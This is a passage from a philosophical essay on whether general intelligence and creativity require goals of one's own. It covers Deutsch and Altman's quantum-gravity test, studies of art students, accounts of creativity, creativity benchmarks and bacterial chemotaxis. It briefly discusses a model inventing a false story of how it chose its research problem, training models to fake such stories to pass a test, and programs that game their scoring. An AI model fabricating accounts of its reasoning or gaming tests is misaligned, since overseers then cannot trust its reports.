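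But an agent can see that its goal has no justification and still want to achieve it. A man may know that he supports his football club only because his father did, admit that he has no reason to prefer it to its rivals, and still go to the match on Saturday. Similarly, Dung's superintelligence writes excellent papers on ethics without caring about ethics. Totschnig's argument works only if the machine cares whether its goals are justified, since otherwise understanding what justification is won't lead it to change them. But if the machine does care, it has a final goal about its own goals, and Bostrom can describe the change of goals as one of his exceptions.

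Totschnig shows that a machine could change its final goal after learning more about the world, provided it had the right kind of concern. Many people seem to have that concern, and he is probably right that not all their changes of direction come from confusion. But Deutsch has to show that a machine without the concern couldn't be intelligent, and neither the dead ends nor Totschnig's argument shows that.

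### Quantum gravity and Altman's question

In September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test to Deutsch over video, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. He asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had figured out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum physics, and could tell the story of how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* says that Deutsch agreed this would be a definitive test. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports, more cautiously, that he would find it convincing evidence.

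Passing the test can be convincing evidence of general intelligence without being necessary for it. Deutsch thinks that people are general intelligences, and hardly any human could pass.

Other tests in physics leave out the choice of problem. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, describes the "Einstein test" proposed by the head of Google DeepMind, in which a model would try to rediscover relativity using only the evidence that Einstein had. The examiner has already chosen relativity as the goal. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports on a set of unpublished research problems collected by the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 per cent of them. That is impressive, but for Deutsch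 it would leave out the main part of human thinking, which he told Altman "is primarily about choosing motivations".

In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), an 83-page attempt at quantum gravity made with Astra's help. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), he used roughly 400 million tokens with Astra, and the result is unverified and contested.

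In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) says the paper doesn't come close to establishing such a theory. For example, it assumes that the theory has the basic symmetry of general relativity and doesn't show that any theory satisfying its assumptions exists. Oppenheim had a group of AI agents list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. They found 21 obstacles. The paper solved a minor one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and didn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim works on a rival theory and hasn't checked every detail of the agents' work, but he knows this approach well enough to be confident in his conclusion.

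Even if the paper had succeeded, it wouldn't have met Altman's description. VentureBeat's reporter writes that human researchers still set the agenda in work of this kind. Astra presumably worked on gravity because Chandrasekaran asked for help.

### Why Deutsch asks for the story

A solution might come from a search towards a target that somebody else defined, or from a person who noticed a problem, tried to explain it, and changed her mind about what she was looking for. In Deutsch's sense only the second is thinking, though both may produce the same equations. Maudlin uses his look-up table to make a similar point about answers in general. A story could describe the failed guesses, the reasons for dropping them, and how the problem came to seem worth solving.

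Sometimes no one can follow how a solution was reached. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model produced a proof about the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists confirmed that the version for computer checking stated the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Their limited understanding doesn't count against the proof, but it would make it hard for Deutsch to say how the model had thought.

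However, a model could make up its story. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including physicists' memoirs, so one could easily write that black holes had troubled it for years. If its developers had in fact told it to work on quantum gravity, in a part of the conversation that the public never saw, the memoir could be moving and wholly false. Or the model might have chosen the problem for reasons it can't report, and then offer the reasons a physicist would usually give. People do this too, for example when they explain their choice of career many years later.

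Investigators could check some of the model's account. They could read its instructions and look for traces of the other problems it supposedly considered. If the account gives a puzzle about black holes as the reason for choosing gravity, they could rerun the model several times without any information about that puzzle. If it still chose gravity every time, the puzzle probably wasn't the reason. These checks require access to the model and its records, so a plausible account in a press release would be weak evidence.

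A model that explains its choice of problem by saying "the user asked me to" may be honest, but it would fail Altman's test. Yet a doctoral student who takes up Erdős's conjecture at her supervisor's suggestion would have to give the same kind of answer, and she is no less intelligent for it. Deutsch could say that she chose to take her supervisor's advice and could have refused. We would need a test for disobedience to tell whether a model could have refused.

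### An exam in disobedience

Deutsch himself thinks that no set exam could do this. He imagines disobedience as a compulsory school subject, with daily lessons, a test at the end of term, and extra credit for pupils who don't turn up. A pupil who stays at home to get the credit is doing what the school wants. Similarly, if developers reward a program for refusing one instruction in ten, its refusals are a kind of obedience. Deutsch concludes that people who want to build an AGI will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

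The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. The school can't tell a rebel from a pupil who is after the credit, but its lessons might still produce some rebels. Parents who praise a child for thinking for herself sometimes raise a woman who ignores even the opinions they most want her to share. So the paradox is a good reason to distrust an exam in disobedience, but a much weaker reason to think that training could never produce real disobedience.

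The quantum-gravity test has the same weakness once developers know about it. They could train a model to produce theories of gravity along with touching accounts of why it cared about them, and the accounts would then reflect the training. The test works better if we notice afterwards that a model has passed it without anyone having prepared it to. This fits Deutsch's remark that, like Turing, he supposes we'll know an AGI when we see one.

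If a model failed the test, we would learn even less, because on Deutsch's view an AGI can refuse to show what it can do. A model that gives no answer on quantum gravity may have found the problem too hard, or it may have preferred to do something else. The examiner could ask which it was, but would then have to check that explanation too.

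## Art students, image generators and whether creativity needs desire

Deutsch thinks choosing what to work on is the main part of human thinking. An experiment with art students seems to support a similar claim about creativity. In 1964 the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi began studying how artists find a problem before they solve it, and published the results in *The Creative Vision* (1976). If creativity begins with finding a problem, a machine that only responds to prompts may not be creative, however good its pictures are.

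### A still life from 27 objects

Keith Sawyer, who wrote his doctorate under Csikszentmihalyi, describes the set-up in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Thirty-one students came one at a time to a studio containing 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each had an hour to choose some objects, arrange them on an empty table and draw them. About half chose quickly and spent the rest of the hour developing a picture they already seemed to have in mind. The others picked things up, turned them over, rearranged them, changed materials and started again. Some did this for 50 minutes and then had to rush.

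Kovar (1983), in *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success*, lists what the researchers compared before the drawing began: how many objects a student handled, how much the student interacted with them, and how unusual the chosen objects were. A student who handled fifteen objects, looked through the prism and chose an object that nobody else had picked would score high. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi thought problem finding continued during the drawing, since an artist may redefine the problem halfway through.

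Csikszentmihalyi then hung the drawings without the artists' names and asked five professors to rate each drawing's creativity, according to *Problem finding in art*. The students who had spent their time formulating the problem got much higher ratings. Five years after graduation, the researchers interviewed 27 of the students about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museums. The problem finders had been far more successful, and eight of the 11 students who had shown the least problem finding had given up art.

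These are small numbers from one art school, and accounts of the study differ slightly. *Problem finding in art* describes Csikszentmihalyi tracing all 31 students, and also mentions a 1985 study by Moore that found the same pattern in middle-school writers. The link with careers may have other causes. A confident student with some family money might feel free to play with a gearshift for 50 minutes and also be able to afford five years of selling very little. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi accepted that problem finding didn't guarantee success and that the need to earn a living also mattered. Kovar adds that we don't know whether the students would have worked the same way outside an experiment.

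Even if we take the results at face value, they don't show that creativity requires goals of one's own. The researchers supplied the objects and told every student to draw a still life from them within an hour. The problem finders chose what to do within that assignment, like the cook whose employers tell her only to keep the household fed. The researchers also scored what the students did with the objects, not how much they wanted anything. Sawyer has since found that the best art teachers teach their students to work this way, which suggests that it is partly a habit people can learn.

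An image generator such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 doesn't have the habit. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a description, to produce a picture. It doesn't try the grapes and then replace them with the gearshift. But a language model could direct the generator, request forty still lifes, compare them, drop the grapes and start again. The combination might do quite well on the three measures. If it did, anyone who still denied that it was creative would need a reason other than how much it explored.

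### Gaut and the spilled paint

Berys Gaut argues that creativity requires an agent. Suppose you walk through a studio and knock over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. The painting meets the standard definition of creativity, but you haven't been creative. Lindsay Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, quotes his other examples, which include an oyster that makes a new pearl. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes add that "creative" is a word of praise, and that we don't praise people for things they aren't responsible for.

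The spilled paint shows that a lucky accident isn't creative, but not that a creative maker must have intentions, because some things happen neither by accident nor on purpose. Brainard, who accepts Gaut's requirement, gives the example of her houseplants growing towards the window. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan puts generative AI in this middle category. He thinks training a neural network is much like tuning a guitar to an open chord, after which it is no accident that the strings harmonise when anyone strums them.

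Pearson and colleagues develop this idea by requiring an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random, since a single good result could be luck. Someone who made a masterpiece by accidentally spilling something probably couldn't do it again. On their view, intentions matter mainly as evidence of this ability. If a potter announces that she will make a blue bowl with a crooked rim and then makes one, we have good reason to think she has the ability. A long run of good bowls would also be evidence, even if she never said anything about them.

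This also weakens the argument from praise, because we admire abilities that people did little to acquire, such as a beautiful singing voice. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter. Pearson and his co-authors found the phrase "creative AI" spreading quickly in books from about 2017, though they admit that some of those writers may be denying that creative AI exists. They also cite a 2022 survey in which people rated artificial agents lower than humans on both agency and creativity. The two ratings tended to rise and fall together, which Gaut could take as support.

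It is also unclear how much intention Gaut can require. He holds that a creative person can't know precisely, before starting, both their aim and how they will achieve it, because then they would only be carrying out a plan. So the intention has to be loose, perhaps just to make something good with these paints. A system that keeps changing a picture until it fits a request is organised around an aim at least as definite. If a desire is only a disposition to act, the system may even have one. Many defenders of the requirement mean a *conscious* intention, which would exclude a system that experiences nothing. That requirement might also exclude much human art, because artists often start without a clear idea of what they are making.

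### Brainard's carpenters

Brainard thinks that creativity also requires curiosity. She imagines two carpenters building dollhouses. One follows an ornate plan from a guidebook exactly, while the other starts with a vague idea and improvises. Both dollhouses are beautiful, but only the improviser has been creative. Brainard argues that creative work always leads its maker to something worth knowing or understanding, which the carpenter with the guidebook never had to look for. Creative work is also an exercise of agency. She thinks it would be very surprising if these two facts were unrelated, so the creative person must be acting partly to find something out, and so must be curious.

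She argues that ChatGPT has no such motive. It wrote her a funny sonnet about cheese when she asked for one, but it couldn't have decided to write one. She accepts that it learns, but says it doesn't matter to ChatGPT whether it learns. She was writing in 2023 about that year's models, and she doesn't claim that a machine could never be curious. Part of her case was that GPT-4 couldn't jot down steps and criticise its own drafts without a user's help, but developers have since trained models to do that before they answer. She also cites ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences, but this is weak evidence either way because developers influence what chatbots say about themselves.

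The step to curiosity seems doubtful. Suppose another carpenter has lost the guidebook the night before her daughter's birthday. She has no interest in what one can do with leftover plywood and just wants to be in bed by midnight. She makes the dollhouse's roof from a cigar box and its stairs from a comb, and the result is lovely. She seems as creative as the improviser. Brainard could say that she must at least have wanted to know whether the comb would work as stairs, but she wanted to know that only for the sake of the dollhouse. If this counts as curiosity, a program that tests an idea to finish an assigned job has something close to it. Otherwise, one can be creative without being curious.

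Brainard's *What is Creativity?* defines creativity as a kind of successful exploration, and exploration may be all that the carpenters have in common. If so, curiosity would be a common cause of creativity rather than part of it. That would fit *A shared novelty seeking basis for creativity and curiosity*, in which psychologists link the two and treat curiosity as a state of seeking novelty.

Brainard also argues from responsibility. She says that creative work reveals what its maker stands for, and that the sonnet doesn't show that ChatGPT appreciates cheese. But a copywriter who hates cheese could write the same sonnet for a dairy, and we'd still call it creative, even though it would show her wit rather than her taste in food.

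Brainard points out that many animals are curious, so curiosity doesn't seem to require high intelligence. She suggests that curiosity may be a deeper difference between our creative achievements and AI's than intelligence is. So even if she is right that a language model isn't creative, it doesn't follow that the model is less intelligent than a curious person.

### Runco's "artificial creativity"

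Mark Runco helped establish the standard definition of creativity, but has since decided that it needs additions. In a 2023 article prompted by AI, he recommended adding authenticity and intentionality. In a 2025 review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, he explains authenticity as honest self-expression, which requires a self, and intentionality as mindful choice, such as continuing to look for ideas instead of taking the first one. He says people also become interested in things for their own sake and find their own problems, whereas an AI system proposes hypotheses only when someone prompts it. He therefore calls its output "artificial creativity", even when it is original and effective. *The authenticity gap* (Kharkhurin and Corazza, 2026) similarly treats generative AI as a tool without the experience behind human creativity.

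The obvious reply is that this excludes machines by definition. Runco openly reasons that if AI can produce original and effective things, the standard definition must be "too liberal". Narrowing a definition to exclude a counterexample can be reasonable. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, Diogenes brought him a plucked chicken, and Plato's school added "with broad nails". But everyone agreed that the chicken wasn't a man, whereas people disagree about whether a good poem by a language model is creative, so Runco needs a further reason.

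Runco (2025), in *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI*, has a good reason to care about the creative process. Psychologists want to know how people create so that they can help them do it, and describing how a machine produces its output wouldn't help with that. Similarly, a teacher should value a rough essay that a student thought out alone above a polished one from a chatbot. Runco worries that schools will otherwise reward the wrong thing. The process matters less to someone assessing the machine, who may only need to know what it can do.

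It is also strange to require intrinsic motivation for every creative act. Michelangelo considered himself a sculptor and accepted the Sistine ceiling commission reluctantly, under pressure from the pope. He may have become absorbed in the work later, but we can call the ceiling creative without knowing whether he did. Runco's claim about prompting is getting harder to apply too, because the mathematics program AutoMath already picks its own problems, though its developer set it up to do so.

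### Evolution as a test case

Evolution is a useful test of whether creativity needs desire, because evolution has no desires. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, some of the differences help them survive and breed, and they pass those differences on. A patch of light-sensitive skin helps an animal notice a shadow. If the patch is slightly hollow, the animal can also tell which direction the shadow came from. Many such steps produce an eye with a lens, though nothing in the process was aiming for one.

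Evolution meets the standard definition of creativity, but Gaut, Brainard and Runco would all exclude it. The spilled paint example doesn't justify that, because although the mutations that produce an eye are accidental, natural selection determines which of them spread.

Excluding evolution also has the odd result that whether something counts as creative can depend on whether the observer believes in a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who believe God made everything in nature could reasonably call a beautiful snowflake creative. Someone who doesn't believe in a designer could agree with them about everything in the snowflake and how it formed, yet deny that it is creative. That is fine if "creative" is a way of giving someone credit, but it is less helpful if we want to know what a process can produce.

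Pearson and his co-authors want to count evolution as creative, but their account makes this difficult. They say people call it creative because it has produced new forms again and again. They also require a creative system to work in a "goal-directed (i.e., non-random)" way, which treats two different things as the same. Natural selection isn't random, but it has no goal. It can't preserve a useless stump for the sake of the good wing it could become in a million years. They have to give up either the requirement of a goal or evolution as an example.

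It seems better to keep evolution as an example of creativity. It has produced more that is new and useful than any artist, and if we refuse to call this creativity, we will need another word for it. Creativity in this sense doesn't require desire or even a goal. Hardly anyone thinks evolution is intelligent, so such creativity isn't enough for intelligence. That fits Sutton's view, because he can say evolution isn't intelligent because it lacks a goal.

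People want something from an image generator, so a closer comparison is an antenna that NASA launched on small satellites in 2006. Engineers specified the signal they needed, and a program varied and selected shapes until it had one that worked, which looked like a bent paperclip. The program came up with a shape that satisfied the engineers' desire.

### Lovelace, Turing and the Lovelace Test

The idea that credit belongs to whoever supplies the impulse is very old. Jonas Bozenhard explains in *Criss-Crossing Creativity* that the ancient Greeks regarded poets as a medium through which the Muses spoke. In Plato's *Ion*, poets can compose well only what the Muse drives them to compose. On this view, poets weren't creative in the modern sense because the impulse came from outside them, and people now give much the same reason for saying that chatbots aren't creative.

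Ada Lovelace made the best-known version of this point about machines in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said that even if a machine never does anything really new, nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't simply grow from what others had taught them. He also disputed the claim that machines can't surprise us. They often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out carefully what they would do. Someone might say that the creative act was his, in noticing the surprise, but he replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same act.

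"Originate" can mean producing something nobody knew how to specify, or being the source of the whole undertaking. Modern programs originate in the first sense. DeepMind's engineers couldn't have told AlphaGo to play move 37, because they didn't know it was a good move. Turing's surprises don't show that machines originate in the second sense, since a machine can surprise us while doing exactly the job we gave it.

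Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They thought a program could pass Turing's test through trickery. A program passes theirs if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output isn't a fluke, such as a hardware fault, and the program can repeat the process that led to it.
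3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the program produced the output.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci built a program called BRUTUS that wrote short stories about betrayal. It failed the Lovelace Test because they knew how they had put the stories' elements into it.

The third condition is hard to apply to neural networks because it depends on what counts as an explanation. Engineers know a network's design, its training method and every numerical weight, so in principle they could follow each multiplication that leads to a poem. If that counts as an explanation, no network will ever pass. But nobody could learn from a list of a trillion multiplications why the poem ends with a heron. Runco quotes Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who said in 2023, "We built it, we trained it, but we don't know what it's doing." If an explanation has to be one that a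 person can understand, a network may pass with almost anything, including a silly mistake about a photograph of a dog.

The test also depends on what the designers know. If researchers work out next year how the heron got into the poem, the program will fail with the same poem it passed with before. Nor does the test detect desire, because a program that wants nothing can still produce a poem its makers can't explain.

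### Unrelated words and uses for a brick

Psychologists usually avoid these problems by scoring the output. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns as different from each other as possible, and a computer calculates how far apart the words are in meaning. "Cat", "parliament" and "thunder" would score higher than "cat", "dog" and "hamster". In the alternative uses task, people think of unusual things to do with an object such as a brick.

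Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people at naming unrelated words. The model was set to always choose the most likely next token, so its score didn't come from added randomness. In a much larger study, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several models with 100,000 people. Some models beat the human average, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any model.

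*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews other such experiments and finds that their results conflict. In one, GPT-4 did better than 151 people on three kinds of test, while in others people did better. The review attributes the conflict to differences in method. Many of the people were also paid volunteers from the internet. Someone paid a fixed fee to list uses of a brick may stop once the list seems good enough, so a low score could partly reflect boredom.

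*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) questions whether the word task measures creativity in language models, since it mainly captures novelty. For comparison, the researchers used one program that picks words at random from a dictionary and another designed to exploit the scoring. Neither program is creative, but the task rewards unrelated words, and words picked at random are usually unrelated. A high score may mean more in people, because most of us find it hard to avoid related words, such as "dog" after "cat".

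As in other tests, the experimenter supplies the goal here, so the scores are not evidence of motivation. The instructions to the models in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), for example, include "The goal is to generate words". A fascinated participant and a bored one could submit the same ten nouns and get the same score. One study put generative AI above the 90th percentile on the Torrance Tests, a widely used set of creativity tests. Runco says these tests estimate a person's potential, and that what people go on to create also depends on motivation and attitude.

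### Research ideas before and after the work

Two studies led by Chenglei Si of Stanford University used a more realistic task. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers in language processing each wrote an idea for a project, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing which ones the machine had produced. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the machine's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The machine's ideas seemed slightly less feasible, though the study was too small to be sure.

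The machine also repeated itself so much that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct. Most of the people had thought of their idea on the spot, so it probably wasn't the one they cared about most.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and his colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the earlier study. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the machine's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The machine's lead disappeared, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

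So the first reviewers had overrated the machine's ideas, which sounded new but turned out less well in practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones may have better ideas. But the design helps to separate motivation from judgement. The people who carried out the ideas, whether human or Claude's, hadn't thought of them, so a human author's determination to make an idea succeed couldn't have helped it during those 100 hours. The human ideas must have held up better because of their content, perhaps because their authors had run enough experiments to know what tends to go wrong. Some may have gained that experience because they loved the subject, and others because they needed a doctorate.

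## Bacteria, people and where goals of one's own come from

A researcher who needs a doctorate loses something if her experiments fail. Some biologists and philosophers think a program can't have goals of its own because it never has anything to lose. They think only living things, or at least things that keep themselves in existence, can have such goals. Their favourite example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

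### How a bacterium finds sugar

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several stiff filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line. This movement, called a run, lasts about a second on average, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a new direction for its next run.

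Without anything to attract it, the cell wanders at random. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains how an attractant such as sugar changes this:

1. Sugar binds to receptors on the outside of the cell.
2. The receptors then make an enzyme inside the cell less active.
3. That enzyme normally keeps up the level of a tumbling signal. The signal now weakens, so the run lasts longer.
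4. Other enzymes add small chemical tags to the receptors or remove them, which gives the cell a short-term memory. It can therefore respond to whether there is more sugar than a few seconds ago.

Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when it happens to be heading towards the sugar and one second when it is heading away. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back, so it ends up 10 micrometres closer to the sugar.

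The cell moves towards sugar without working out where it is. Endres (2026) explains in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that the cell can set off in any direction after a tumble, and only the length of its runs favours the sugar. Measurement errors lengthen some runs and shorten others, but they cancel out on average when the concentration changes only gradually. This may be why *E. coli* manages with about one per cent of the information that reaches it, a figure that Henry Mattingly and his colleagues calculated. In their simulations, an ideal cell that used all the information climbed the gradient a few times faster, according to *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026).

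### Why sugar matters to the cell

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis" for a system that continually makes its own parts. A bacterium makes proteins and a membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions the proteins need to work. If these processes stop for long, the cell falls apart. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that living things have a purpose of their own because they must keep working to exist.

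Enactivists, who think that minds grow out of the activity of living things, have developed these ideas into a theory of goals. One of them, Ezequiel Di Paolo, pointed out that self-production by itself distinguishes only between being alive and being dead, so it doesn't explain why a lot of sugar is better for a cell than a little. He argued that an organism must also have what he calls adaptivity, the ability to register that it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive and to do something about it. With adaptivity, things can go better or worse for the cell while it is still alive.

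A program can move the way the cell does. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) mentions a simulated three-bead swimmer that developed a run-and-tumble pattern under a genetic algorithm, which varies programs and keeps the more successful ones. The simulated swimmer gets a low score if it misses the sugar, but it doesn't need food.

Experiments complicate the claim that the cell swims towards sugar because sugar is food. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, the biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't digest and ignores others that it can. So the cell seems to respond to whatever activates its receptors, whether or not it benefits. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* reviews later research suggesting that metabolism does steer some bacteria, and perhaps *E. coli* too.

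An enactivist can reply that a cell chasing a useless chemical is making a mistake by its own standard, because it may starve. If sunlight warms a thermostat and causes it to cool a room that is already cool, only the people in the room are worse off. That seems a real difference between the cell and the thermostat. But Adler's result also suggests that natural selection, rather than the individual cell, matched receptors to food.

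### Lee, Haugeland and Jaeger on what programs lack

The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee bases a definition of intelligence on this history. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* summarises the argument of his book *Birth of Intelligence*. Genes fix the behaviour of single-celled organisms. Animals with brains can also learn, which lets them cope with changes too fast for evolution. Lee thinks the brain is still an agent of the genes, as a manager is an agent of the owner, because natural selection eliminates brains that prevent their genes from being copied. AI similarly works for people. Lee concludes that it isn't truly intelligent, because it solves problems that humans chose, and a truly intelligent system would "seek solutions to any problems for its own sake".

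On Lee's own account, though, human brains also work for something other than themselves, namely genes, so if that disqualifies AI, it should disqualify people too. Lee stresses that genes don't control the brain completely. Addicts, for example, pursue rewards that do nothing for their genes. But programs also depart from their designers' purposes, like the ones that went round in circles for points, and that doesn't make them more intelligent. It is also unclear why intelligence must serve its owner, since the butler showed considerable intelligence in arranging someone else's dinner.

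Writing about language in 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland similarly complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". To follow a story about a man who burns a letter, a reader has to understand what the man stands to lose, and Haugeland doubted that a machine with nothing at stake could do this. Language models now explain stories and jokes fairly well, so caring seems less necessary for this skill than he expected. The models probably got the skill from millions of writers who did care, as Haugeland could reply, but that only explains where it came from.

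Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, gives a much fuller argument that AI "agents" aren't agents. He thinks general intelligence requires agency, and agency requires the drive to stay alive that comes with self-production. A program may choose among tasks without help, but he says it always does so on behalf of the people who built it.

Jaeger adds two other differences between organisms and computers. A cell's genes encode the enzymes that read them, so its software and hardware are inseparable. Engineers keep the two separate in a computer so that it can run almost any program. A program also works in a "small world" where someone has already defined every problem, while organisms live in a large one where they must first identify what is relevant. Jaeger doesn't deny that programs beat people at well-defined tasks, among which he includes long mathematical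 proofs, so Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture would not refute him.

Part of Jaeger's conclusion is built into his definition, because he lists setting and adjusting one's own goals among the abilities that make up general intelligence. His simplest example also doesn't support his point about relevance. He says that even a bacterium can deal with the problem of identifying what is relevant, since it distinguishes food from poison. But it does this with evolved receptors, which in Adler's experiments responded to certain chemicals whether or not the cell could eat them. If that counts as identifying what is relevant, it is hard to see why a machine with well-chosen sensors couldn't do it too.

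### What language models lack and what they still do

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also take the bacterium as their model of an agent, but they look more closely at how language models work. They require an agent to meet three conditions:

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| It produces or sustains itself | It makes its own membrane and proteins | People build it and keep it running |
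| Its own needs determine what is good or bad for it | Sugar feeds it and poisons damage it | Developers choose the standard it learns from |
| It is the source of what it does | It swims towards the sugar by itself | It mostly reacts to prompts |

The last condition excludes cases where a system benefits without doing anything. A nurse who looks after a patient serves the patient's goals, but the patient hasn't acted. Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models partly meet this condition when developers give them memory, plans and tools, because they can then give themselves instructions.

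Their evidence on the second condition is out of date. They say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but a programming agent that runs its own tests will detect a failure and try again. They could answer that the standard, a program that passes its tests, still came from outside. That is their main point, and better error-checking doesn't refute it.

Barandiaran and Almendros are just as critical of people who dismiss these models as parrots. They report that the models have passed tests of common sense that researchers designed to be especially hard for them. This is hard to square with Jaeger's view that programs can't deal with common sense. They describe a chatbot as a "library-that-talks". Its text has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote what it learned from. For example, a model's recipe adds the onions before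 the stock because cooks who wanted a good soup wrote their recipes that way.

They also think the models can affect what people intend in a way that earlier tools didn't. Suppose a man starts an email to his landlord without quite knowing what he wants, and the model suggests asking for a lower rent. He likes the idea and sends the email. A typewriter could only have helped him write down a request he had already decided to make.

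### Whether life is sufficient or necessary

If a bacterium has goals of its own, then having them isn't enough for intelligence. The cell has a memory of a few seconds and one simple strategy, which works well because it requires so little information. Jaeger himself says that this kind of agency requires no thought or intention.

So the biological view has to be that goals of one's own are necessary for intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that minds arose through the evolution of agents, not through playing chess. This is good evidence about how animals became intelligent, but there may be other ways to become intelligent, just as diamonds form underground but can also be made in factories.

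Life may not be necessary for having goals, because a machine could maintain itself. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, but he doubts that the simulation would be alive. The machine could be physical, though, such as a group of robots on the Moon that mine ore, build solar panels, and make the chips they run on. If they neglected the panels, they would stop for good. Jaeger thinks that such a machine would need materials and computer designs that nobody has, and nobody may well have them for a long time. He also observes that a program can be stored and reloaded without harm, whereas a cell has to keep working to exist. But laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for years, and the cells swim towards sugar again after they thaw and recover.

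Barandiaran and Almendros don't even require a system to make its own physical parts. They think a person's habits can form a network that sustains itself and has norms too. For example, a philosopher writes philosophy partly because she thinks of herself as a philosopher, and the writing reinforces that. This description doesn't obviously rule out a machine.

However, a machine that maintains itself isn't necessarily more intelligent than one that doesn't. Suppose the hospital's oracle moves into the lunar base and now depends on the robots' success. Things can go well or badly for it, and it may even care, but it still gives the doctor the same diagnosis for the same symptoms.

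### The regress argument

Robin Hill asks in Communications of the ACM where a computer's wants could come from. If the want is in the program or the data, we still have to ask how it got there. If a random error produced it, it wasn't deliberate, so it hardly counts as an act of will. Hill finds no place in the mathematical description of a computer where a want could originate.

We can ask the same question about people. The hired cook who came to care about her grandmother's recipes seemed the clearest case of someone making her own goals. Suppose she chose this goal because she thinks traditions are worth preserving. She thinks so because of Sundays in her grandmother's kitchen, and she didn't choose her grandmother. If she says she reconsidered at twenty and decided that traditions do matter, she must have used some other standard to decide, and we can ask where she got that one.

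The full argument goes like this:

1. If a goal is entirely self-generated, its holder must have chosen it.
2. To choose a goal, rather than pick one at random, one needs a standard for choosing.
3. If that standard came from outside, the goal isn't entirely self-generated.
4. So the holder must also have chosen the standard, using an earlier standard, which they must also have chosen, and so on without end.
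5. Nobody has made infinitely many choices. People's first standards come from their genes, their upbringing and their culture, or from chance.
6. So nobody has entirely self-generated goals.

Galen Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, uses an argument of this form against ultimate moral responsibility. He argues that people act as they do because of the way they are. To be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be responsible for the way they are, which would require having chosen it according to principles they had also chosen. Strawson concludes that this is impossible because nothing can create itself. He adds that chance doesn't help, since people are no more responsible for chance events in their brains than for their genes.

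The argument seems sound if "self-generated" means that nothing outside ultimately contributed to the goal. But then it can't distinguish people from programs, and anyone who says that intelligence requires self-generated goals in this sense has to conclude that no human is intelligent.

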